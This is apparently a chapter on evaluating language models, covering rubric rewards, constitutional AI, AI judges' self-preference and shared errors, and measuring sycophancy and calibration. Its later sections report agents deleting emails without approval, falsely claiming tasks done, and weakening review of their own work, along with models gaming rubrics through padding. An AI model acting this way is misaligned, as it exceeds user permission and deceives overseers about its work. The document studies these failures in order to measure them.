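In the dementia example, response A loses because of an eight-point deduction for its error about the drug. If the deduction were less than four points, A would win. Without the error, A would lead by 19 points to 15, but swapping the number of points given for comforting the father with the number given for explaining the case for honesty would put B ahead by the same margin. Medical training helps an expert predict how the father will react, but it doesn't determine how much a family should value honesty.

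Many criteria depend on judgements about what a response ought to do, even before anyone assigns points. Borgohain and Mariathas had three language models classify HealthBench's shared criteria as factual, procedural or normative, where normative criteria require such a judgement. By majority vote, about 70% were normative, although the models often differed on which ones.

The weights used in training are just as much a matter of choice. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) set the weights by hand, with 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a common mistake. They got better results when a judge model read the whole rubric and gave a single grade, but a single grade doesn't show how the judge weighed the criteria.

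Raters who vote for the response they prefer also weigh warmth against accuracy, but their votes don't record how. When the weights are published, a critic can at least recalculate the scores with different ones. If the same model leads under every reasonable set of weights, the objection matters little. If the leader changes, as it does on HealthBench with the adjustment for length, evaluators should report both rankings.

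### Training models on the criteria

Developers also use rubrics as rewards, which extends reinforcement learning to tasks that no program can check. The check used for mathematics is the simplest kind of rubric, and its only criterion is that the final answer is correct. Rubrics can supplement such checks or replace them. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes mathematics rubrics that penalise faulty reasoning steps that a check of the final answer would miss.

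Once a developer trains a model on a list of criteria, however, the model may learn to satisfy the list instead of giving better answers. It could earn the five points for medical advice in the dementia rubric by adding a sentence about calling a doctor to every reply, even when the user doesn't need it. OpenAI warns that longer answers can raise rubric scores without making a model more useful or safer. Negative criteria help only against faults the expert foresaw.

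Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical questions. For each question, a stronger model wrote a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria from a reference answer. The best rubric method raised the HealthBench score by up to 31% in relative terms, compared with training on a judge model's overall grade from 1 to 10. But giving the judge a reference answer may produce most of that gain without a rubric. In another experiment, on 1,000 held-out HealthBench prompts, training on overall grades gave a score of 23.9%. Letting the judge see a reference answer raised it to 31.7%, and using rubrics written from reference answers raised it to 35.9%. Rubrics written by physicians did about as well, at 34.8%.

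The main HealthBench result is also less independent than it looks, because GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training rewards and graded the final responses. Results on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions with known answers, are better evidence that the models learned more than how to satisfy a grader. The relative gain over training on overall grades was 7% on those questions. For medical advice, a more direct test would have physicians who had not seen the rubrics compare the two models' answers blind.

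## AI feedback and AI judges

In the study of medical rubrics, one model supplied the training rewards and also graded the final responses. One model often fills both roles because human ratings are slow and expensive. According to the survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), developers use judge models to compare models, to reward them in reinforcement learning and to filter training data written by other models.

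### Constitutional AI and RLAIF

Anthropic introduced constitutional AI in 2022 to make a model harmless without having people compare harmful responses. The method starts with a model that RLHF has made helpful, even to users with bad intentions. After the model answers a question such as how to get into a neighbour's wifi, the developer has it criticise and rewrite its answer using one of 16 written principles, such as an instruction to look for anything illegal or unethical. After several rounds with different principles, the developer trains a base model to reproduce the rewritten answers, as it would with human demonstrations.

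The newly trained model then writes two responses to each prompt. A feedback model receives the prompt, a principle picked at random and the two responses, labelled A and B, and chooses the one that fits the principle better. The developer records the probability $p$ that it assigns to A. The reward model's loss is

$$L = -p \log \sigma(\Delta) - (1-p)\log \sigma(-\Delta)$$

where $\Delta$ is A's lead over B in reward score. With $p = 1$ this is the ordinary RLHF loss. With $p = 0.8$ the loss is smallest when A leads by $\log 4$, or about 1.39 points, so the reward model also learns how sure the feedback model was. The remaining steps are those of RLHF. In Anthropic's version, people still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness.

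Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) is the general name for this approach. Lee and colleagues at Google (2023) compared it with RLHF on summarisation. About 70% of the time, people preferred each method's summaries to those of a model trained only on demonstrations, and they liked the two methods equally well. Because people judged the summaries, the evaluation did not depend on the model that had given the feedback. The result is good evidence that AI feedback can replace human votes for short summaries, at least as measured by readers' preferences.

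Written principles make the intended standard public, but how they apply in each case depends on the feedback model's interpretation. If it scores a confident tone as honesty, it will repeat that error across thousands of comparisons, whereas a pool of human raters will probably include some who don't make it.

### Judge models in testing

An early and influential study, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), proposed using judge models for open-ended questions that have no reference answer. In pairwise comparison, the judge model sees two responses and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it gives one response a score. The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of models, from 45 pairs for 10 models to 4,950 for 100. Single-answer grading needs fewer judgments, but it can miss small differences between responses, and its scores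 may shift when the evaluator changes the judge model.

Judge models have their own biases. Many favour a response because of its position, so evaluators often submit each pair twice, in both orders, and treat contradictory verdicts as a tie.

The effects of presentation are harder to cancel out. EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (2026) describes a preprint from Microsoft and Yonsei University in which GPT-4o often changed its choice after researchers recast answers as comprehensive lists. In separate tests, changing the length of answers reversed its choice 36.6% of the time. Some reversals may have been reasonable, because rewriting an answer can also add or remove content. GPT-4o is also an old model by now. In an extreme case, Zheng and colleagues (2025) got top win rates on automatic benchmarks with a "null model" that gave the same text in response to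 every question.

### When the training judge and the test judge share errors

Using a judge model in both training and testing creates a circularity. Let $q$ be the true quality of a response, $s_1 = q + e_1$ the score from the training judge, and $s_2 = q + e_2$ the score from the test judge, where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the judges' errors. The average change in the test score after tuning is

$$\Delta s_2 = \Delta q + \Delta e_2$$

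Tuning a model against an AI judge can raise the judge's score by improving the model's outputs or by increasing the judge's error in their favor. If the judge used for testing shares those errors, its score also tends to rise, whether or not the outputs improve.

A simple model shows how much this can matter. Suppose that quality and errors are normally distributed over the responses a model might write, that the errors are unrelated to quality, and that tuning selects responses with a high $s_1$. The share of the measured gain that reflects real improvement is then

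$$\frac{\Delta q}{\Delta s_2} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{\mathrm{Var}(q) + \mathrm{Cov}(e_1, e_2)}$$

If quality and both judges' errors each have a variance of 1, all of the gain is real when the errors are uncorrelated, two-thirds when their correlation is 0.5, and half when the two judges are identical. If the responses differ little in quality, so that $\mathrm{Var}(q)$ is only 0.1, 17% of the gain is real when the correlation is 0.5.

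A different test judge therefore helps if its errors are less related to the training judge's, even if it is no more accurate. A noisier judge with unrelated errors gives the right average gain in this model, though the evaluator needs more responses to measure it. Giving the test judge information that the training judge lacked, such as a reference answer or a program's output, may make their errors less related than switching to another company's model would.

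Using a judge from a different company removes some shared errors. *Preference Leakage* (Li et al., 2026) found that judge models favour models trained on data written by the judge itself or by a related model. The paper describes this bias as harder to detect than those already known.

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, looked for favouritism within model families. Nine language models answered 596 prompts and graded all the answers, and three trained people also graded each answer. A regression then estimated how much a judge raises the scores of its own answers, or those of other models in its family, when the human grade is the same. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave extra credit to themselves and to other models in their families, while Llama 3 8B gave its own answers lower scores.

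However, the human grades in this study were noisy, so a regression that uses them to control for quality corrects too little, and some of the remaining difference in quality can look like favouritism. This might explain part of the result for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were among the strongest of the nine.

Models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models and found that on one leaderboard's questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, random wrong guesses would match a third of the time. Models that shared a developer or an architecture had more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither.

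*Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Struber et al., 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Judge models gave higher scores to models that made mistakes like their own. An evaluator who trains with one company's best model and tests with another's therefore gets a more independent test, but probably not as independent as the use of two companies suggests.

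### Self-preference

The most closely studied shared error is self-preference, a judge model's tendency to favour its own responses. In September 2026, Arena reported that judge models prefer their own responses 70% more often than people do. At that rate, if people chose a model's responses in 40% of comparisons, the same model acting as judge would choose them in 68%. Comparing judges with people accounts for some models writing better responses, but it uses people's preferences as the standard, and a judge may disagree with voters because it has detected an error they missed.

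Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to hold quality constant instead. Twenty models answered 100 prompts, and two others, GPT-5 Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored the answers from 0 to 10. The researchers treated two answers as equally good if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good ones, seeing each pair in both orders. The researchers counted how often each model chose its own answer both times and subtracted a baseline from comparisons between other models' answers.

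| Judge model | Chose its own answer in both orders | Baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56.8% | 41.6% | +15.2 points |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 points |

Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no significant bias. An average such as Arena's can therefore hide judges with the opposite bias. A result near zero also doesn't prove that a judge is fair. Llama 3.2 3B showed no significant bias, but its baseline was only 0.7%, which implies that it almost always chose by position.

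The weak point of this design is that two language models decided which answers were equally good, and their scores had a correlation of only 0.66. If both models overrated Claude's answers, Claude's preference for the other answers was correct. As a check, three human experts grouped answers of similar quality in a sample chosen to be difficult, and their groups matched the automatic classification for 79.8% of pairs. Having biased judges compare answers on five separate qualities, such as accuracy and clarity, reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

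Checkable tasks avoid this problem because a program or an answer key determines which answer is better. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used mathematics problems, multiple-choice knowledge questions and coding tasks. They had eleven models compare their own answers with those of seven others, then analysed the cases in which exactly one of the two answers was correct.

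Models that were better at a task were also better at judging it, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90. When Qwen2.5-72B compared answers to mathematics problems and preferred its own, it was right 96.6% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time.

The two figures are compatible. Suppose a judge and a rival answer 200 questions that only one of them gets right, and the judge is right on 180. If the judge prefers its own answer on 170 of those and on 17 of the other 20, then 91% of its self-preference is deserved, but it still picks the wrong answer on 85% of the questions that only the rival got right. The measured share of deserved self-preference was high partly because the seven rivals included weak models. A judge assessing a stronger model will face many more questions that only the other model gets right.

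Judges were less likely to defend a wrong answer when they wrote out their reasoning before the verdict, and models trained for long reasoning did best. The 86% figure comes from a model that gave its verdict immediately, so it probably overstates the problem for current models, which usually reason first.

Not all self-preference is favouritism. A judge that miscalculates 17 times 23 as 381 instead of 391 will prefer the wrong answer whichever model wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that studies of self-preference often confuse such errors with favouritism, and estimate that separating them could reduce measurement error by 89.6%. An evaluator can separate them by checking how often the judge accepts the same kind of wrong answer from another model. For a leaderboard, though, the cause matters little, because the judge's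 own model gains points either way.

Some self-preference seems to depend on recognition. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) found that models which had learned to recognise their own text better also favoured it more. Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, reduced the bias by replacing a few words with synonyms, but it returned when they removed the differences in style more thoroughly. Hiding the author's name or rewording a response is therefore not enough to make a judge neutral about its own text.

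### Agreement on single items and agreement on rankings

A judge model can be poor at predicting single votes and still rank models correctly. Suppose voters prefer model A to model B 55% of the time, and a judge gets 30% of the individual votes wrong at random. The judge gives A a win rate of 0.7 × 0.55 + 0.3 × 0.45, or 52%. A is still ahead, and 10,000 comparisons are enough to show this, because the margin of error is then about ±1 point.

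Another judge might match 94% of the votes, with all its errors in B's favour. It would give A only 49% and rank B first. The number of errors determines how often a judge agrees with the votes on single items, but its agreement on rankings depends on whether those errors favour particular models.

AutoEval, which Arena introduced in July 2026, scores new models with a reward model trained on millions of Arena users' votes, rather than an ordinary judge model with instructions. The reward model predicts votes 8–10% more accurately than GPT-5 and Gemini 3 do as judges. To score a new model, AutoEval takes real prompts and responses from the site, has the new model answer the same prompts, and converts the difference between the two responses' reward scores into a fraction of a vote. Arena then combines these artificial votes with the human votes for other models and calculates a score in the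 usual way. The process takes less than an hour, and Arena updates the score once enough people have voted.

To test AutoEval, Arena trained the reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and applied AutoEval to more than 40 models released later. The rank correlation with the eventual human scores was above 0.98. A correlation that high is easier to reach when models differ widely, because most pairs are easy to order. Choosing the better of two models was harder, and AutoEval was right more than 90% of the time only when the true gap exceeded 10 points. It was always right when the gap exceeded 15.

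A gap of 10 points is small, equivalent to a win rate of 51.4%, and human votes cannot separate models within 5 points of each other either. AutoEval is therefore a good substitute for early votes, although it may not show which of two closely rated models ranks first.

These results validate AutoEval as a predictor of votes, not of correctness. If voters reward citations that do not support a claim, a reward model trained on their votes will learn to reward them too, and its correlation with later votes will stay high. Arena also suggests using AutoEval to shortlist the most promising models from a large pool. A developer who does this with many versions of one model risks overoptimisation, and the 0.98 figure may not hold for the selected versions.

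### Testing whether a judge can replace a rater

Before using a judge model, an evaluator can test whether it rates at least as well as a human. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a procedure that needs at least three human raters and 50 to 100 items. The evaluator leaves out one rater at a time and checks whether the judge model or the omitted rater agrees better with the remaining raters.

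Suppose three raters mark a response as pass, pass and fail, and the judge model also passes it. If the evaluator leaves out the third rater, the judge agrees with both remaining raters and the third rater agrees with neither, so the judge wins. If the evaluator leaves out the first rater, the judge and the first rater each agree with one of the two remaining raters, so they tie.

For each rater $j$, let $\rho_j^f$ be the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as the rater, and $\rho_j^h$ the share on which the rater does at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both. The judge beats rater $j$ if the data show, at the chosen level of significance, that

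$$\rho_j^f > \rho_j^h - \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is an allowance for the lower cost of the judge. It passes if it beats at least half of the raters, after a correction for testing several raters at once.

The allowance $\varepsilon$ can decide the result. Suppose the judge does better than a rater on 22 of 100 items, worse on 16 and equally well on 62. Then $\rho_j^f$ is 0.84 and $\rho_j^h$ is 0.78. With $\varepsilon = 0$, the judge's lead of 0.06 is about one standard error, which is not significant. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the allowance is added to the lead, giving 0.16, or 2.6 standard errors, and the judge counts as beating this rater. With enough items, the same allowance lets a judge pass even if it is slightly worse than the people it replaces.

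Calderon and colleagues tested six language models with four prompting methods on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one combination of model and prompting method passed. Because only one of several combinations had to pass, this result doesn't mean that a typical judge passes.

*AltRA-Test* (2026) adapts the idea to datasets in which different people rated different items. It repeatedly draws several human ratings for each item, replaces one with the judge's, and checks whether agreement among the ratings falls by more than a set margin. About 100 items were often enough, and language models passed in about half of the setups. Whether they passed depended mainly on the task, so a pass on one task is weak evidence about another. Neither test guarantees a fair comparison between models, because a judge can agree well with raters overall and still favour its own responses.

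### Correcting judge grades with a few human ratings

An evaluator can also use an imperfect judge and correct its average. Many evaluators instead treat a judge's output as ground truth or just combine several prompts, according to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), which corrects for the rates at which the judge approves correct and wrong responses. Prediction-powered inference, a method from Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), doesn't need these rates. The judge grades many responses, people grade a small random sample from the same source, and the estimate is

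$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J_i \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\big(H_k - J_k\big)$$

The first term is the judge's average grade on $N$ responses. The second is the average difference between the human grade $H_k$ and the judge's grade $J_k$ on $n$ other responses that both graded.

Suppose a judge passes 78% of 10,000 responses. On another 400, the judge and a human rater give these grades:

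| | Human: pass | Human: fail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: pass | 268 | 48 |
| Judge: fail | 12 | 72 |

The judge passed 316 of the 400, or 79%, and the rater passed 280, or 70%. The correction is −9 points, and the estimate is 78% − 9%, or 69%. Its variance is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(J)}{N} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(H-J)}{n} = \frac{0.172}{10{,}000} + \frac{0.142}{400} \approx 0.00037$$

The 95% interval is therefore about ±3.8 points, compared with ±4.5 for the 400 human grades alone. Without the judge, the evaluator would need about 565 human grades to get an interval this narrow, so the 10,000 judge grades replace about 165 human ones. A later version of the method gives the judge's grades less weight when they are less informative. In this example it narrows the interval to about ±3.5 points, and it prevents a bad judge from making the estimate worse.

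More judge grades would hardly help, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 400 comparisons. Even unlimited judge grades, weighted in the best way, reduce the number of human grades needed by at most a fraction $\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between human and judge grades. Here $\rho^2$ is 0.39, although the judge agreed with the rater on 85% of responses.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, proved more generally that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction of this kind can cut the number of ground-truth labels needed by more than half. For example, if a model answers 90% of questions correctly and the judge correctly grades 90% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones, $\rho^2$ is again 0.39. The savings in their experiments were below the theoretical limit.

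This limit matters most for the newest models, which may be better than any available judge. It does not apply to a judge that is more accurate than the model, perhaps because it has a reference answer.

Each model also needs its own correction. If a judge overrates its own responses by 9 points and a rival's by 2, subtracting the average of 5.5 from both scores would still leave the judge's responses with an unfair lead of 7 points. Comparing ten models therefore takes ten human-labeled samples, one from each model's responses.

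Both remedies carry over the faults of the human ratings. In the earlier example, raters approved 74% of a model's responses although only 60% were correct. If a judge approved 82% of them, prediction-powered inference would move the estimate to the raters' 74%, not the 60% that were correct.

In the alternative annotator test, a judge that shares the raters' errors has an advantage over one that does not. Suppose two of three raters accept a refund program that can pay the same refund twice. A judge that also accepts it beats the rater who found the fault and ties with the other two, while a judge that finds the fault only ties with all three. If all three raters accept the program, the judge that finds the fault loses to each of them. However, the test needs only 50 to 100 items, so an evaluator may be able to pay experienced programmers to spend an afternoon on each program, instead of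 using raters who spend ten minutes.

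## What evaluators can still measure reliably

Evaluators can measure a tuned model more reliably when they ask narrow questions whose answers don't depend on how much anyone liked the response, such as whether a refund program it wrote ever pays twice. Besides correctness, they can measure how the model's answers change with the prompt, how often it shows a behavior they defined in advance, whether its confidence is justified, and how it differs from an earlier version.

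### Correctness on checkable tasks

When a task has checkable answers, evaluators can estimate how often the model is right on tasks like those in the test. This is the last step of the holdout method, and preference tuning doesn't change it, because 17 times 23 is 391 however the model was trained. A program can also check whether a letter of condolence follows an explicit instruction, such as a limit of 100 words, but not whether the letter is comforting.

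Evaluators need reference answers to measure factual accuracy. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes four benchmarks from Google. Parametric tests whether a model can answer questions without looking anything up, and a typical question is who played harmonica on the theme of *The Rockford Files*, an American television series. Search questions require the web, Multimodal questions are about images, and Grounding tests whether a long response relies only on a given document. The table gives accuracy for two pairs of models, with 95% margins.

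| Benchmark | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parametric | 63.2 ±2.0 | 76.4 ±1.8 | 55.8 ±2.1 | 43.2 ±2.1 |
| Search | 63.9 ±2.0 | 83.8 ±1.6 | 77.7 ±1.6 | 62.4 ±2.1 |
| Multimodal | 46.9 ±3.6 | 46.1 ±3.6 | 44.1 ±3.5 | 41.8 ±3.5 |
| Grounding | 74.2 ±2.0 | 69.0 ±2.1 | 69.6 ±2.1 | 50.0 ±2.3 |

Kaggle, a data-science platform, runs the tests and keeps some of the questions private so that developers can't train on them. This safeguard is weaker for Google's own models because Google built the benchmarks. Google's Gemini 3 Pro ranked first among the 15 models in the December 2025 results.

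Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on everyday factual questions is probably higher than 76.4%, because the researchers chose less popular topics and kept only questions that a group of open models found difficult.

Judge models grade the responses, which is easy when the reference answer is a person's name but harder for Multimodal, where a response must cover the essential facts on a human-written list and contradict none of them. In a comparison with human raters, the judge accepted 64.2% of the responses that the raters thought covered the facts and 17.4% of those they thought did not. Given the judge's other reported error rates, the raters must have passed about 56% of this sample for coverage and the judge only about 44%. The raters also confirmed only 63% of the contradictions the judge reported. The ±3.6 points in the table reflect the limited number of questions, not the judge's errors. If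 the judge is equally strict with every model, the ranking still holds, but the percentages are probably too low.

A correct answer may still be useless or rude, or rest on bad reasoning. Evaluators also learn little from fixed questions about the accuracy of factual claims a model makes unprompted in conversation, which Arena's factuality audit is meant to check.

### Changing one thing in a prompt

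Evaluators can measure some effects without an answer key. To find out whether a model gives in to users, they ask each question in two separate conversations, only one of which includes the user's opinion, and count how often the answer changes. Because language models sample their words, some answers would change anyway, so evaluators also ask each question twice without the opinion as a control.

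An evaluator can ask a model 200 multiple-choice questions, three times each. The first two prompts are identical, and the third adds "I think the answer is B", where B is wrong. The evaluator then compares the second and third answers with the first.

| | Plain repeat: same answer | Plain repeat: different answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With opinion: same answer | 148 | 6 | 154 |
| With opinion: different answer | 36 | 10 | 46 |
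| Total | 184 | 16 | 200 |

With the opinion, 46 answers flipped, or 23%, with a 95% interval from 17% to 29%. But 16 answers, or 8%, flipped with no change to the prompt. The opinion's own effect is the difference between the two rates. Only the questions on which the two comparisons disagree contribute to it:

$$\hat{\Delta} = \frac{b-c}{n} = \frac{36-6}{200} = 0.15$$

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{(b+c)/n - \hat{\Delta}^2}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.21 - 0.0225}{200}} \approx 0.031$$

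Here $b$ is the number of questions whose answer flipped only with the opinion, $c$ the number whose answer flipped only on the plain repeat, and $n$ the total number of questions. The opinion raised the flip rate by 15 points, with an interval from 9 to 21. An evaluator without the control would have attributed the full 23% flip rate to the user's opinion.

The direction of the flips also matters. If 34 of the 46 moved to B, compared with 3 of the 16 in the control, the opinion shifted answers towards B and did not just make them less consistent. A further control would add a sentence of similar length with no opinion in it, such as "I was talking about this with a friend yesterday", to test whether any extra text has the same effect.

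None of these calculations uses the correct answers. The evaluator needs them only to make sure that the user's opinion is wrong, and doesn't need them at all if the test compares prompts in which the user holds opposite opinions. For the dementia question, the user could favour honesty in one prompt and evasion in the other. Someone must then decide whether the advice changed, but that is easier than deciding which advice is better.

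The same method can measure how the order of the options affects a model's choice. A test listed in Mikhail Doroshenko's newsletter of benchmark results in April 2026 covered 27 models and reported how often each model's choice changed when the order did. Xiaomi's MiMo V2 Pro had the lowest rate, at 19.8%. Some of those changes may be random variation, which repeating the test in the original order would reveal.

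A low flip rate is not always good. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has a flip rate of 0%, and a model should change its answer if the user offers a sound argument.

### How often a defined behaviour occurs

Evaluators can also estimate how often a model shows a specific behaviour, such as wrongly refusing a request. They define the behaviour, collect a sample of responses or sessions, have each one marked for whether it contains the behaviour, and report the share that do with an uncertainty interval. Unlike rubric grading, this doesn't require anyone to weigh the behaviour against other qualities.

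The definition must also specify the denominator. If an agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) deletes files without permission in 10 of 1,000 sessions, the rate is 1%. If the agent had access to files in only 200 of those sessions, the rate is 5% among sessions where it could have deleted any.

Evaluators can often tell from the record of an agent's actions whether a behaviour occurred. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes how Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an agent to suggest which emails to delete and told it to wait for her approval, but it started deleting them anyway. An evaluator can identify this failure by comparing her instruction with the deletions, without judging how helpful the agent was.

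The agent's own account is less trustworthy. The Decoder's *An OpenClaw AI agent asked to delete a confidential email* describes a test in which an agent wiped its local email program and reported the problem solved, while the email remained in the online inbox. An evaluator relying on the agent's reports would have counted this failure as a success.

In October 2026, Arena launched its Alignment Index, which compares 27 models across 90,000 agent sessions with real users. It counts three kinds of failure. An unauthorised action exceeds what the user requested or permitted. False attribution means attributing something to the user that the evidence contradicts, and deceptive completion means claiming an unfinished task is done. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the highest-scoring models, and newer generations did better than older ones. Even the leading models sometimes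 deleted files without permission or claimed to have done checks they hadn't done.

The index has a strong basis for comparing models because Arena assigns agent sessions to models at random. Different models should therefore get similar users and tasks, though the site may switch models mid-session if a response is about to fail. Each model has about 3,300 sessions on average, so the measured rate of a behaviour that occurs in 2% of sessions has a margin of error of about ±0.5 percentage points. That is small enough to distinguish a 2% rate from a 3% rate, but not from a 2.3% rate.

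Arena defines the three failures on its help page, but doesn't say there or in its launch summary who or what labelled the sessions. A language model probably did most of the labelling. Arena reports that one week's agent sessions averaged about 16.5 tool calls each, so people would need a very long time to read 90,000 sessions closely, and it already uses AI to check facts in its chat rankings.

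Labelling errors matter especially for rare behaviours. If a behaviour occurs in 1% of sessions, and a judge model detects 90% of those cases but also flags 1% of clean sessions, the measured rate is

$$0.01 \times 0.9 + 0.99 \times 0.01 \approx 1.9\%$$

This is almost twice the true rate, and more than half of the flagged sessions are clean.

Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describes a procedure that reduces such false alarms. Claude Opus 5 judged 8,600 real coding sessions against detailed definitions, which Transluce refined by reading flagged cases. GPT-5.6 Sol then argued against each verdict Opus had marked severe, and Transluce reviewed the cases where the two models disagreed.

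Transluce found severe monitor evasion, in which an agent weakens the review of its work without permission, in 1.9% of 4,990 sessions from the public SWE-chat dataset (interval about 1.5% to 2.3%). In 3,671 of Transluce's own sessions, the rate rounded to 0.0%. The rate therefore depends on the users and their tasks as well as the models. Transluce warns against using its data to compare models, because each model had a different, non-random set of sessions.

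The procedure is better at removing false alarms than at finding missed cases. If researchers read 200 unflagged sessions and found nothing, up to about 1.5% of all unflagged sessions could still contain the behaviour, which would make the true rate almost twice the measured rate.

According to SmarterArticles, researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon found in October 2026 that agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of test runs. This is compatible with Transluce's figure of 1.9%, which counts only severe cases of one narrower behaviour in ordinary use.

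Independent repetition can show whether a result depends on one team's software. The Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) tested three agents for data leaks on the same 12 tasks, with each institute using its own testing system. No agent completed every task both correctly and safely. Twelve tasks are too few to estimate a failure rate, since an agent that passed all 12 could still fail up to 22% of the time.

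### Stated confidence and accuracy

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. Of the answers it gives with 90% confidence, about 90% should be correct. To test this, an evaluator has it attach a probability to each answer on questions with known answers, then groups the answers by that probability. An invented model might give these results on 1,000 questions:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
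|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 400 | 300 | 75% | 15 points |
| 70% | 300 | 195 | 65% | 5 points |
| 50% | 300 | 150 | 50% | 0 points |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each group:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_g - \text{confidence}_g\big| = 0.4(15) + 0.3(5) + 0.3(0) = 7.5 \text{ points}$$

where $n_g$ is the number of answers in group $g$. The 95% interval for accuracy in the top group is 75% ±4.2 points, so the overconfidence there is not a chance result.

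Calibration is worth testing after preference tuning because raters miss more mistakes in assertive responses, so tuning may reward unjustified certainty. OpenAI's 2023 "GPT-4 Technical Report" gives a calibration error of 0.7 percentage points before post-training and 7.4 after it, on part of the MMLU test. The report measured confidence as the probability the model assigned to its chosen option, not as a figure it stated to a user. Current models may behave differently.

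Artificial Analysis's Omniscience index is a more recent but cruder test that scores declining to answer above answering wrongly. A correct answer adds a point, a wrong one subtracts a point, and declining scores zero, with the total scaled to run from −100 to 100. In April 2026, Doroshenko listed Claude Opus 4.7 second among 367 models with a score of only 26. A model could get this score with 60% right, 34% wrong and 6% declined, or with 40% right, 14% wrong and 46% declined. Anyone deciding whether to trust the model's answers therefore needs the separate percentages.

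Good calibration does not make a model informative. The invented model is right on 64.5% of questions overall. If it claimed 64.5% confidence every time, its calibration error would be zero, but users could no longer tell which answers were more likely to be right. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), reflects both calibration and informativeness, and lower is better. The invented model scores 0.228, barely better than the 0.229 it would score with constant confidence, because its overconfidence cancels nearly all the benefit of knowing which answers are more likely to be right.

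These tests also use probabilities that most users never request. A model might report 70% confidence when asked for a number and still write "the answer is clearly B" in ordinary conversation. To detect this mismatch, an evaluator has to test the wording itself, for example by asking readers how sure the response sounds.

### Two versions on the same prompts

Developers often want to know whether an update improved a model, which is easier to measure than how good the model is. The evaluator runs both versions on the same prompts and averages the change in a metric such as accuracy or the rate of wrongful refusals.

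Using the same prompts for both versions of a model makes the comparison more precise. Suppose the old version gets 800 of 1,000 questions right and the new version gets 820. If the scores are treated as separate samples, the 2-point gain has a margin of error of ±3.4 points, so it could be due to chance. But if the update fixed 50 answers and broke 30, the formula for paired prompts gives a margin of about ±1.7 points. The evaluator can then be fairly confident that the model improved, and can also read the 30 broken answers.

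An average over several tests can hide a decline in one of them. In Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025), Gemini 3 Pro averaged 68.8 over the four benchmarks, up from 62.1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the company announced the results, it highlighted that the newer model made 55% fewer errors on Search and 35% fewer on Parametric. But the newer model scored 5.2 points lower on Grounding, with a margin of about ±2.9 if the two scores are treated as independent, and its Multimodal score hardly changed.

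GPT-5.1 scored lower than GPT-5 on all four benchmarks, and by more than 12 points on three of them. Different settings, such as how long each model reasoned, may explain part of a decline that large, so evaluators should keep settings the same or report how they differed.

The scoring method also has to stay the same. Arena used to rank agents partly by how quickly they recovered from a failed command, so a model got no credit for making no mistakes. On 12 October 2026, Arena began counting failures per command instead, using a judge model to detect them, and many models' scores shifted although the models had not changed. The new measure is probably better, but a developer comparing model versions has to rescore the older version with it.

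A fixed set of prompts reveals only the changes in behavior it covers, which is why OpenAI's prepared prompts did not reveal the sycophancy of its April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

### Faulty tests

All these measurements can give similar results when repeated and still be wrong. A faulty test may reject the same correct answer every time.

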